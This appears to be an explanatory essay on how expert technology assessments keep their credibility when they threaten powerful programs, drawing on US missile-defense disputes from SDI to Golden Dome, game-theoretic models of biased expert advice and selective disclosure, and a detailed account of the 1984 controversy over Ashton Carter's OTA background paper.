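# What Kept Expert Technology Assessments Credible When They Threatened Powerful Programs

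## Technology assessment, credibility and missile defense: the background

A technology assessment is an expert study, made for public decision-makers, of whether a technology will work, what it will cost or what harm it may do. Governments have ordered such studies on acid rain, polygraphs, missile shields and, more recently, artificial intelligence. When a finding counts against a program that an administration has already promised, the program's supporters have reasons to doubt the study and whoever wrote it, and the study does little good unless some of them believe it anyway. The United States has had this quarrel over missile defense repeatedly since the 1980s. Those cases offer evidence about which institutional arrangements keep an unwelcome expert finding believable and which fail.

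The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines the term more broadly in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), to include an innovation's indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. The narrower sense fits the missile-defense disputes better because they have mostly concerned performance and cost. In those disputes, the assessor is the person or body that conducts the study, and the program owner is the agency, administration or company whose plans an adverse finding would hurt.

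GAO's assessments also differ from its ordinary audits, which often make recommendations. The assessments may list policy options but don't endorse any. This practice is called neutrality, and many people in the field believe it protects the assessor, though it is not yet clear whether it does.

### Why governments commission awkward studies

Part of the answer is that a government consists of several bodies with different interests. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Congress stated that its own support agencies were not designed to give legislators adequate, timely and independently developed information about the effects of new technology. Without such information, legislators have to rely on the executive branch, where the agency that knows most about a program is often the one asking for money to build it. Congress therefore created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA),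 which advised it from 1974 to 1995. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an early commentary on the act in *Resources*, argued that assessment could promote technologies as well as restrain them, since some desirable technologies lack a producer with enough incentive to push them.

Even a program's supporters may want an independent estimate of its cost. Gen. Michael Guetlein, the director of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's plan for a nationwide missile shield, puts its cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes cost estimates for Congress, estimates $1.2 trillion. In November 2026 Senate appropriators wrote that they support the program, but in the same document they pointed to the large gap between CBO's figure and those from the program office. Their draft bill would require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of enactment, according to DefenseScoop's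 *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Lawrence (2026) notes in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that Republicans, the president's party, lead the committee.

Program owners sometimes commission the reviews that criticize them, as the Pentagon's missile-defense office did in 1998 when it asked a panel under Gen. Larry Welch to review its work. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives one reason why missile defense in particular needs outside reviews. It traces many wasted efforts in the field to presidential advocacy and political urgency, which brought ideas to prominence before the Pentagon had vetted them. Program owners also have a self-interested reason to commission such reviews, since a favorable verdict carries more weight in a budget hearing when the reviewers were free to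 give an unfavorable one.

### Four kinds of success

People who call an assessment successful may mean that others believed it, that it was right, that someone acted on it, or that the organization that produced it survived. Assessments meet some of these criteria but not others more often than one would expect.

The Pentagon rushed the Patriot missile system, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, to the 1991 Gulf War to stop Iraqi Scuds. Early claims of success were believed widely enough that some people used them to argue that stopping intercontinental missiles was feasible. The House Committee on Government Operations later investigated and found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds. The early claims were easy to believe because most of the audience wanted them to be true. An adverse finding is harder to make credible because it has to convince people who did not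 want that conclusion.

In 1998, the Welch panel told the missile-defense office that the program was in a "rush to failure" and needed fundamental restructuring. The panel was right, but its warning had little lasting effect. Four years later, the George W. Bush administration set a 2004 deadline for deployment and exempted the system from the Pentagon's usual rule of testing before buying. According to the American Physical Society, the military fielded most of the interceptors before their design had made a successful intercept. Defense officials later acknowledged that the externally imposed schedule and weak oversight had caused significant reliability problems.

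Legislators acted on CBO's Golden Dome estimate while it was still in dispute. Guetlein rejects the estimate, and its accuracy will stay unknown for years. CBO priced 20 years of a system that would fully carry out the president's executive order, while Guetlein priced ten years of his own architecture. The gap between the two figures was enough for appropriators to demand a third without deciding who was right.

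Since 2002, Congress has required GAO to report every year on the progress of the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the office that hired Welch. GAO has kept reporting, and in 2020 it was still describing delays and reduced test objectives. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, although the office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* says OTA's reports were widely regarded as nonpartisan and thorough.

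### Five questions about any assessor

How vulnerable assessors are to pressure from the program owner depends largely on who appoints and can remove them, who pays them, who grants them access, who reviews the draft, and who decides on publication. The same questions apply to a congressional office, a committee of physicists, and a government laboratory that tests AI models.

A program owner who can dismiss an assessor has little need to dispute its findings. To guard against this, Congress gave each party half the seats for legislators on OTA's governing board, so that neither could outvote the other on the choice of a director. Cutting an assessor's funding takes longer, because it has to wait for the next budget, but it can be done without anyone mentioning a particular report. An assessor may also depend for money on the people who read its findings, as OTA did.

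Access is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a refusal to grant it can look like ordinary secrecy. A senior CBO official said in August 2026 that the Pentagon had refused CBO's request for briefings to inform its analysis of Golden Dome's costs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein has insisted that outside estimates rest on a misunderstanding of his architecture. He may be right, but only the Pentagon could have corrected the misunderstanding, and as long as it withholds the design, the same objection can be made against every outside study.

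A draft may go through expert review and classification review. Expert criticism improves a study, and GAO asks the relevant agencies and outside specialists for comments before it publishes. Classification review, a government check for secret information, can delay a report or remove passages from it. Outside readers cannot tell whether a passage was cut to protect a secret or to protect a program. The last question is who decides on publication. The American Physical Society's own council approves the release of its studies. An assessor whose client makes that decision is much less certain that anyone else will read the work.

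An assessor has statutory independence on any of the five questions that a law settles. The 1972 act, for example, required executive agencies to give OTA information on request. If the answer depends on an official's goodwill instead, a new official can change it. Only cases can show whether a legal right to information holds up against a determined refusal.

### How missile defense works, and why experts disagree about it

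An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, releases one or more warheads above the atmosphere, and leaves them to coast to the target. A flight from North Korea to Boston covers about 11,000 km in roughly 40 minutes. The American Physical Society divides such a flight into three phases, and each has advantages and disadvantages for the defense.

| Phase | Duration | Advantage for the defense | Difficulty |
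|---|---|---|---|
| Boost (engines burning) | 3 to 5 minutes | Bright exhaust; the warhead is still attached | Interceptors must start within about 500 km, or already be in orbit |
| Midcourse (coasting in space) | 20 to 30 minutes | Time for more than one attempt | Light decoys follow the same path as the warhead |
| Terminal (re-entry) | Under a minute | Air strips away light decoys in the last 10 seconds or so | Each site protects only a small area |

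Most current American systems against long-range missiles destroy the warhead by colliding with it. A booster carries a small kill vehicle into space, and the kill vehicle steers itself into the warhead's path. Distance makes this very hard in the boost phase, while the missile's engines are still burning. An interceptor flying at 5 km per second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 km, and North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. Interceptors in orbit can pass close enough to a launch site, but they don't stay there, so many hundreds or even thousands would be needed to always have one in range of a single launch.

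Lasers and particle beams would make travel time unimportant. A laser beam crosses 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, and a particle beam is nearly as fast. The difficulty would instead be power, because the weapon has to hold enough energy on a small, fast, very distant target for long enough to damage it. Physicists could calculate what that would take and compare it with the devices in their laboratories, so they could assess these weapons long before anyone had built one.

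The main obstacle in midcourse is deception. An aluminized balloon and a heavy warhead travel together because there is no air to slow them, and the attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon to make it look like the decoys. An attacker could also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to blind the radars. These methods are called countermeasures, and much of the disagreement among experts stems from different assumptions about them.

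The estimated performance of a missile defense depends heavily on whether its misses are independent of one another. The ground-based system in Alaska and California has 44 interceptors, and in 20 tests since 1999 its interceptors destroyed the target 11 times, or 55 percent. If the defense fires four interceptors at each warhead and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 percent. Against ten warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.041)¹⁰, or about 34 percent, and the defense has used 40 of its 44 interceptors. If the misses share a cause, such as a design flaw or an inability to pick out the warhead, the extra shots add little, and the chance of missing a single warhead stays close to 45 percent. Decoys weaken the defense further, because at four shots per object, one warhead and ten decoy balloons would use up all 44 interceptors.

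Even the 55 percent figure overstates the system's ability, because the tests were scripted. When the tests included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. A defender of the program can fairly reply that early tests of any weapon are simple. A senator hearing both arguments has no practical way to check them and has to decide whom to trust.

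Whether a missile defense works also depends on the attack it faces. In April 2024 Israeli and American defenses stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the Iranian ballistic missiles on course for Israel, and most observers considered that a success. The same interception rate against nuclear warheads aimed at cities would be catastrophic.

Most of the cases come from three American programs meant to stop different kinds of attack. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983 to defend against a massive Soviet strike. The Pentagon organization that ran it, the SDIO, initially focused on lasers, particle beams and other advanced weapons. The national missile defense program of the 1990s, from which today's ground-based system grew, was meant to stop only an accidental launch or a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. Golden Dome, which President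 Trump ordered in January 2025, returned to a broader goal, stopping all kinds of missiles from any adversary.

Program owners can move between these aims. In September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome's priority was a surprise strike on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The following month, in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) saw no prospect of a successful defense against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future, and discussed the smaller goals separately. Both physicists had also led the American Physical Society's study, so the article and the study should not count as independent judgments. The study covered only North Korean missiles and forecast that American capabilities against them would also stay low for the next 15 years.

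### What the evidence can and cannot show

Several kinds of evidence bear on what protects an assessor, but none covers all four kinds of success. Theories of expert advice explain why an arrangement ought to help, but not how often it does. Case histories can trace who appointed a panel, who delayed its draft and who changed their mind, though a single case seldom shows which of several protections mattered. Checking a forecast against later events shows whether the assessor was right, but not whether anyone believed the forecast at the time. Comparisons between institutions can link features to survival, but the institutions are few and differ in many ways. Only surveys and experiments can change one feature while holding the others constant, but their subjects are usually members of the public, who have much less at stake than a general defending a program.

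All the historical evidence is also limited to disputes that became public. If an official commissions a study privately and then withholds it, there is no public record of it. In 2010, by contrast, Congress passed a public law instructing the Secretary of Defense to have JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, study whether American defenses could tell warheads from other objects. Outsiders therefore knew about the study, although the Missile Defense Agency did not release an unclassified summary until seven years later.

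The missing cases probably distort the picture in two ways. Assessors who reached the public tended to have some advantage, such as a legal mandate, a famous name or a friendly committee chairman, so the record makes these advantages look common and contains little about how people without them fared. The record also lacks studies that program owners read, accepted and quietly acted on, because nobody fought over them. Nobody can therefore estimate from the known cases how often governments suppress unwelcome findings. They are more useful for showing which of the five powers the program owner used once a fight had begun, and whether the assessor had any protection at that point.

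## What theories of expert advice predict

A legislator who cannot check the physics in a report can still ask who wrote it and what that person stood to gain. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this situation, in which an expert knows something a decision-maker doesn't and the two usually want somewhat different things. The decision-maker allows for that difference, and the expert expects this. The models predict how much the decision-maker can still believe when both reason this way.

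*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper in the field, divides most work on expert advice into two families. In one, the expert can say anything, because nobody can check the claims and lying carries no penalty. In the other, the expert can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Government scientists' advice has elements of both. A senator cannot check their opinion that a laser will never be powerful enough, but can in principle compare a test record with what happened.

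### Advice that nobody can check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the free-talk case. Suppose a program has flaws of some severity between 0 (none) and 1 (fatal), with every value equally likely, and legislators want to cut its budget by exactly that fraction. The assessor knows the severity but dislikes the program, and always wants a cut 0.1 larger than the legislators would choose. They know this too. (The numbers are illustrative, as they are in all the examples that follow.)

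An exact report cannot stay believable. If legislators took the assessor's figure at face value, the assessor would add 0.1 to it. They would learn to subtract 0.1, and the assessor would then add more. With a bias of 0.1, however, the assessor can credibly give a vaguer report, saying only whether the severity is above or below 0.3. Legislators respond with a cut equal to the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.65 or 0.15. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the assessor would like a cut of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The assessor prefers the smaller cut when the severity is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, and so has no reason to lie about the range.

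Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, restated the result for this evenly spread case. In a slightly rearranged form, the number of ranges the expert can credibly distinguish, N, is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

where b is the expert's bias. A bias of 0.02 allows five ranges and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more there is only one range, from 0 to 1, and the report is worthless. Sobel and Crawford showed that the general pattern holds well beyond this example: a biased expert in effect reports only a range, and under some further assumptions the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences converge. Almost forty years later Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist. The theorem itself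 was correct, and they supplied a sound proof.

In the example, the alarming range, from 0.3 to 1, is more than twice as wide as the reassuring one, so this assessor's good news is more precise than the bad news. The formula also gives only the most information the assessor can convey. If legislators decide to ignore the assessor, the assessor has no reason to say anything useful, which makes ignoring the report sensible. Two committees facing the same expert could therefore learn different amounts, and the model alone does not determine which learns more.

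### The same finding from three assessors

Many disputes come down to a blunter question, whether the program will fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of failure after the finding = odds before × (chance of this finding if the program will fail ÷ chance of this finding if it will work)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and it contains everything about the assessor that should matter to the reader. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) used such ratios to define when one piece of news is more favorable than another. A message that is equally likely whatever the truth is has a ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's beliefs.

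In the table, three assessors all report that the program will fail. The neutral assessor has no stake in the answer and is right 80 percent of the time, the opponent is known to dislike the program, and the third works for it. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assessor | Chance of saying "it will fail" if it will | Chance of saying so if it will work | Likelihood ratio | Belief in failure, starting from 50% | Belief in failure, starting from 10% |
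|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Known opponent | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% | 13% |
| Employed by the program | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% | 63% |

The opponent catches nearly every failing program, but would probably have said the same about a good one, so the finding raises an undecided reader's estimate of the chance of failure only from 50 to 58 percent. The employee misses most failures but almost never condemns a program that works. The last column describes a reader who believed in the program and initially gave failure a 10 percent chance. Only the employee's finding raises that reader's estimate above 50 percent, and these are the readers an adverse assessment has to persuade.

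Favorable findings, by contrast, are more persuasive from the opponent than from the employee. An undecided reader's belief that the program will fail drops from 50 percent to about 6 percent if the opponent concedes that it will work, but only to about 42 percent if the employee endorses it.

The employee's warning is so persuasive because the employee rarely raises false alarms. Having an interest in the program matters only as evidence of that low rate. Something must also deter the employee from lying, because if lying had no consequences, a person who always wanted the program to continue would never report a failure. Professional conscience might do this, or colleagues who can check the work. Even then, these convincing warnings are rare. When failure is as likely as success, the employee issues an adverse finding in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the neutral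 assessor.

### Who would pay to find out

In the theories discussed so far, the assessor knows the answer from the start. Gilligan and Krehbiel asked why anyone would make the effort to learn it. They studied congressional committees and wanted to explain why a majority of the House would agree to rules that prevent the House from amending a committee's bill, as majorities increasingly did in the late 19th century.

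In their model, a policy p produces an outcome p + w, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The committee can learn w by doing a study, which takes resources. The full chamber sees whether the committee has done the study but not what it found. The committee's preferred outcome differs from the chamber's by b, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one it prefers.

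If the chamber can amend freely, it takes what it can infer from the bill and sets policy to suit itself. Both sides gain equally from the reduced uncertainty, but the committee bears the whole cost. It therefore skips some studies that would have been worth more to the two of them together than they cost. A take-it-or-leave-it vote gives the committee a further reason to do the work, because it can then pull policy toward its own preference. Where the committee would study the question only under such a rule, the chamber gains from accepting it if

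σ²[1 − (4b)³] > b²

The left side is the value of the information, where σ² is the initial uncertainty (the variance of w, here 1/12). The right side is what the chamber loses by deferring to the committee. With a bias b of 0.1, the information is worth 0.078 and the loss is 0.01, so the chamber gains by deferring. That gain disappears at a bias of about 0.2.

Bodies such as GAO can only inform, so nobody offers them this kind of reward. But Gilligan and Krehbiel's other remedies are to lower the cost of the study or choose people whose preferences are closer to the chamber's. In the 1970s, after several sessions ended without a national energy law, the House created an Ad Hoc Committee on Energy and gave it special staff. Its members were more moderate on energy than those of many other committees that handled the subject.

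The argument for outside funding applies even to an unbiased assessor. Such an assessor would be believed, but would do too little work if it paid the full cost while others shared the benefit. Public funding solves that problem, but the model doesn't include the possibility that the funder withdraws the money.

Bias can also affect what an expert chooses to learn. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) modifies Crawford and Sobel's model so that the expert must pay for information. In this version, a biased expert shares everything they know but chooses to learn less. A candid report can therefore still reflect bias. For example, a program office could disclose all its test results but never test its interceptors against realistic decoys.

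### What silence reveals

When an expert can withhold the truth but cannot falsify it, others can draw conclusions from what the expert leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may label the box vaguely but not falsely. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

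The formal argument rests on one condition:

price after the seller's disclosure ≥ price if buyers knew the true quality

A seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will accept less than full disclosure would bring. If sellers with good and bad boxes used the same vague label, buyers would pay a single price between what the two are worth, and the seller with the good box would do better by giving the exact number. The same reasoning then applies to the best of the remaining sellers, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing, a process economists call unraveling.

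Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer treats missing data with "extreme skepticism," and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this result requires a buyer who can detect concealment, which amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few observations. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A senator reading a two-page summary of a long test program should likewise assume that the omitted results are no better than the worst one reported.

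Grossman found that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when nobody can check a claim in advance but both sides can observe the result later. One of his examples is a lawyer who charges $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. A program owner could make a similar offer by agreeing in advance that funding will end if a test fails. Legislators could treat a refusal as some evidence that the owner doubts the program will pass.

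Complete unraveling requires that silence have no innocent explanation. Military programs nearly always have one, because some of their information really is secret. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 40 percent of an office's findings are adverse, and that it withholds 70 percent of the adverse ones and 20 percent of the favorable ones. Out of 100 reports it withholds 28 adverse and 12 favorable, so the chance that a missing report is adverse is

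28 ÷ (28 + 12) = 70 percent

Only 12 of the 60 published reports, or 20 percent, are adverse. Anyone who considers only those reports will think adverse findings are half as common as they are. If a fixed rule instead made the office withhold 20 percent of adverse reports and 20 percent of the rest, a missing report would be adverse 40 percent of the time, like any other, and its absence would not make an adverse finding more likely. The suspicion therefore comes from the office's discretion over what to publish, not from secrecy alone.

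People can draw this inference only if they know that a report is missing, as outsiders did with the JASON study that Congress ordered. They could draw the same inference from the later halt to public US reports on AI models.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding an expert can make the others disclose less and leave the decision-maker worse off. It also shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each should, roughly, expect a more informative study to bring the other closer to his or her own starting view. A general who sincerely believes a missile shield will work should therefore expect good evidence to move critics toward his view. If he denies them access, either he is less confident than he sounds or he has another reason, such as keeping a design secret.

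### What to look for in real disputes, and what the models omit

The models make three predictions that we can test against past assessments. First, they predict that adverse findings will persuade people most when they go against the assessor's own interest, so a program's supporters will take a warning from its own staff more seriously than the same warning from a critic. Second, people will give less weight to a finding from a known opponent of the program, even when it is correct, but they will not disregard it entirely. Third, when the program's owner can choose whether to publish a report, people will treat a missing report as bad news, and they will stop doing so when a rule removes that choice. It would count against the models if supporters dismissed insiders as readily as critics, or if people who knew of unpublished reports were not suspicious of them.

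These predictions concern whether a decision-maker will believe a finding. In the models, a decision-maker who believes a finding acts on it, but real governments often believe a finding and don't act. The Welch panel's warning should have been unusually credible because the program's own office had hired the panel, but it changed little.

Some audiences also do not update their beliefs according to Bayes' rule. A senator whose state builds the interceptors may have little reason to find out whether they work. Other readers may be willing to learn but never consider what a missing report would have said. Experimenters have since examined this possibility along with the other predictions.

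Fear of dismissal is also missing. If it cut both of the employee's rates in the table to a tenth, the employee would warn about 3 percent of failing programs and 0.2 percent of sound ones. The likelihood ratio would still be 15, so an adverse finding would be just as convincing, but readers would see one in 1.6 percent of cases instead of 16. The employee's endorsements would become almost meaningless, lowering belief in failure only from 50 percent to 49. If legal protection instead raised the rate of warning about failing programs to 80 percent while false alarms stayed at 2 percent, warnings would be more common and also more persuasive, with a ratio of 40. On these illustrative numbers, protecting an assessor from the program owner does not reduce credibility, as long as the protection does not also produce more false alarms.

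The models assume that everyone knows the expert's bias, but in practice the two sides argue over it. This is probably the omission that matters most in politics. If an undecided reader thinks an assessor is equally likely to be the neutral one in the table or the opponent, an adverse finding raises that reader's belief in failure to 66 percent, compared with 80 percent if the reader knew the assessor was neutral. The finding also raises the reader's suspicion that the assessor is an opponent from 50 percent to 63, because opponents issue such findings more often. For the believer who gave failure a 10 percent chance, the suspicion rises to 74 percent. Both readers are reasoning correctly. A program owner can therefore weaken a finding by giving people reason to doubt the assessor's neutrality, without disputing any of the calculations.

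## Congress's technology office and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984 to 1988

OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board chose the director, decided which full studies went ahead, and approved each one before OTA released it. In 1984 the chairman was Representative Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat, and the vice chairman was Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican. A committee chairman could request a study alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1985). The minority party could therefore request studies too, through the chairman.

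A critic of OTA, Warner (1984), gives the most detailed account of how it made a full report, in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, which the conservative Heritage Foundation published that November. A report took one to two years and cost about $500,000. A small staff team ran the study and hired outside experts for much of the work. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumers, usually met three times to criticize the study, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review the draft. The staff could reject criticisms but had to list the main ones, with replies, in a memo to the director and then the board. Board meetings averaged less than an hour because members' aides had usually settled disagreements beforehand.

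Warner believed that some OTA staff had set out to discredit SDI, but he judged the office's quality controls overall to be about as careful as those of GAO and CBO. That judgment may be more persuasive than praise from OTA's supporters because it came from a critic.

OTA also practiced neutrality. John Gibbons, the physicist who had directed the office since 1979, wrote that it tried to set the facts straight, show where experts agreed and explain why they disagreed on other points. But OTA did not always clearly separate findings from recommendations. In summarizing one study from this period, it wrote that American shipping and shipbuilding needed major new or revised federal policies to stay healthy. This was advice, although it did not commit anyone to a particular policy.

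### A paper that skipped most of the procedure

OTA also published shorter background papers on subjects that might later need a full study. These papers did not need the board's approval, because the director and the board interpreted the 1972 act's rules on "assessment activities" as covering only full reports. The director could also spend up to $30,000 on preliminary work without asking the board.

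After President Reagan's speech on missile defense in March 1983, OTA expected Congress to ask about it. It hired Ashton Carter to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles as they rose. Carter, who would become Secretary of Defense in 2015, was then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had previously worked at OTA. The paper cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit on what the director could approve without a vote. OTA may have priced the work to avoid a vote, but the narrow margin is the only evidence Warner offers.

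In November 1983, when Carter was about halfway through his paper, Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish his findings before hearings the following April. On March 22, 1984, a month before the paper was published, the board ordered a full assessment of missile defense, for which it would be one starting point. Stevens warned at that meeting that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking up such partisan subjects.

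### Why Carter thought a near-perfect shield too remote

Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, complained that supporters and skeptics alike often failed to say what a defense would have to achieve. He therefore defined a near-perfect defense as one that would let through no more than 100 megatons of explosive power, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal. He called this threshold very generous, since five megatons on the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

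Earlier in the paper he had worked through the proposed weapons one at a time. His first example was a laser powered by a chemical reaction and carried on a satellite. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and even with perfect optics the angle of spread, in radians, cannot be smaller than about

1.2 × wavelength ÷ mirror diameter

Carter assumed a 20-megawatt laser with a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter and a mirror 10 meters across. The beam then spreads at an angle of 0.32 millionths of a radian and makes a spot 1.3 meters wide at 4,000 km. Each square centimeter of that spot receives 1.5 kilowatts. Carter estimated that a missile built with modest care could absorb about 10 kilojoules per square centimeter before it failed, so the laser would have to hold the spot on it for 6.6 seconds. At 2,000 km the spot has a quarter of the area, so 1.7 seconds is enough.

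The next step was to count satellites. Carter supposed that future Soviet missiles would burn for 180 seconds, like the American MX, and that the defense would lose the first 30 while it confirmed the attack and waited for the missiles to climb. In the remaining 150 seconds one laser could destroy about 90 missiles at 1.7 seconds each. If the Soviet Union launched all of its 1,400 missiles at once, the United States would need about 15 lasers within range. Satellites in low orbits keep moving, however. In Carter's arrangement of 32 orbital positions, only about three would be over or near the Soviet Union at any moment, so the United States would need 10.7 lasers in orbit for each one in position:

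15 × 10.7 ≈ 160 satellites

Carter told readers not to attach significance to the precise numbers in his designs. He was more interested in how the total changed when either side acted differently.

| Change from the basic case | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| The Soviet Union doubles its missiles to 2,800 | 320 |
| It bases all 1,400 missiles in one region | 500 |
| It shields its missiles and spins them in flight | 960 |
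| It builds missiles that burn out in under a minute | 800 to 1,600 |
| Its missiles burn as slowly as the existing SS-18 | 90 |
| The United States makes each laser 100 times brighter | 20 to 30 |

A supporter of SDI could point to the last row, and Carter conceded that nothing fundamental ruled out such lasers. But each would have to be about 10 million times brighter than the one the Air Force was then carrying on a test aircraft, and shielding the missiles would push the number of lasers needed back above 100. Even at an extremely optimistic efficiency, he estimated, the United States would also need about 1,000 space shuttle flights to put up enough chemical fuel and equipment to destroy 1,000 missiles.

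Anyone with a calculator can repeat these steps, but accepting Carter's overall verdict required trusting him. He wrote that nobody could prove future technology would fail, and that the question was unavoidably one of technical judgment. He thought the deeper difficulty was that the opponent would keep adapting. Someone had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed defense, and the Soviet Union needed to find only one way through. It could also use bombers, cruise missiles or smuggled bombs, which a missile shield would not stop.

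Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that neither public expectations nor national policy should rest on it, and he believed that most informed specialists agreed. He left open whether partial defenses were wise, calling the question controversial. The first conclusion was the one people quoted, and it goes beyond physics. A strictly neutral assessor would have called the prospect remote without saying what policy should rest on, because whether a country should base policy on a remote prospect also depends on how much it values such a defense.

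### The demand to withdraw the paper

In March 1984 Carter and Peter Sharfman, who managed OTA's international security program, gave the draft to a senior official in the Army's missile-defense office and asked whether it was accurate and whether any of it was sensitive. The official returned it on April 10 and said it contained sensitive material controlled by the Department of Energy and the SDIO. According to Warner, OTA never asked the SDIO for clearance and apparently never consulted the Energy Department.

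OTA sent the paper to its board on Monday, April 23. Pressler released it on Tuesday, although board members customarily had at least three days with such a paper. On Wednesday Gibbons read large parts of it to the Foreign Relations Committee. On June 4 William H. Taft IV, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw it. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

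Warner cited three sets of critics on the alleged errors: the SDIO's own technical study team, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the scientists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, who wrote jointly to a senator. He said that they had exhaustively detailed the paper's shortcomings, but he did not describe any of them, so his readers had to take the technical case against Carter on trust. Two of the three also had institutional reasons to defend SDI, since the study team belonged to the program and Los Alamos was a government laboratory that designed weapons.

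Warner was much more specific about the choice of author. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defense for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI, in the same month that OTA published his paper. One member of OTA's advisory council, a group of outside experts separate from the panels for each study, said the office should have foreseen the controversy and guarded against a slanted conclusion. Warner reported that the council also told Gibbons not to let anything similarly flawed appear again. In September 1984 the council's members included James Fletcher, who had led the Pentagon study that laid out the SDI research plan, but Warner did not name the member who had complained. The council chairman's statement in OTA's annual report contained praise and some advice about workload but did not mention Carter.

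The complaint about secrecy was more serious. Carter had a high security clearance and had spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where scientists briefed him on a secret project to power an X-ray laser with a nuclear explosion. A Livermore scientist wrote to Stevens that the paper revealed ideas that had never appeared in the open literature, and called Carter's behavior "at best unethical." Carter had written in the paper that the important features of these weapons rested on well-known physics and that much of the discussion was 20 years old. Where a figure for the X-ray laser was secret, he used a round number and calculated the best performance that physical laws would allow.

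That answer is reasonable on the numbers but weaker on procedure, because an Army official had told OTA which two agencies to ask and OTA had asked neither. Whether Carter had revealed a secret remained unsettled. A Pentagon inquiry found none of the department's own people "deliberately culpable," and the FBI told Senator Orrin Hatch that it could not investigate without a request from OTA's board or an executive agency involved. The bureau added that the senators' request for the paper had made the question moot. According to Warner, the Pentagon was reluctant to ask for an investigation because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public and admit flaws in its own procedures.

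Critics also objected that people mistook one consultant's paper for an official verdict. Warner gave examples, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, who recommended the paper as an OTA report. OTA was partly to blame. The preface explained how a background paper differed from a full assessment, and Carter took sole responsibility for errors of fact or judgment, but Gibbons's performance at the hearing made it look as though the office shared the paper's conclusion.

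Gibbons responded to the Pentagon by asking three people to review both the paper and the department's criticisms: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general; and William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research and engineering. All three commended the paper and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it, and he kept it in print.

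Warner dismissed all three as unsympathetic to strategic defense, and they did have earlier connections to the paper or to OTA. Carter had quoted Townes in the paper, calling a perfect defense "quite impractical," and had thanked Kent in the acknowledgments. Perry sat on OTA's advisory council and was about to become its chairman. But they were hardly typical opponents of a weapons program. Townes often advised the secretary of defense and had led two Pentagon task forces, and Kent and Perry had spent much of their working lives on American weapons. Gibbons could have asked the Pentagon to name one of the reviewers. He would have risked a split verdict, but Warner would have found a favorable opinion from that reviewer much harder to dismiss.

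### What OTA changed

OTA told Warner that it would be doubly careful to treat controversial subjects fairly. Gibbons promised the board a "careful retrospective view" of the episode, and OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard procedure for clearing future reports. OTA's annual report described Carter's paper in three sentences and left out his main conclusion.

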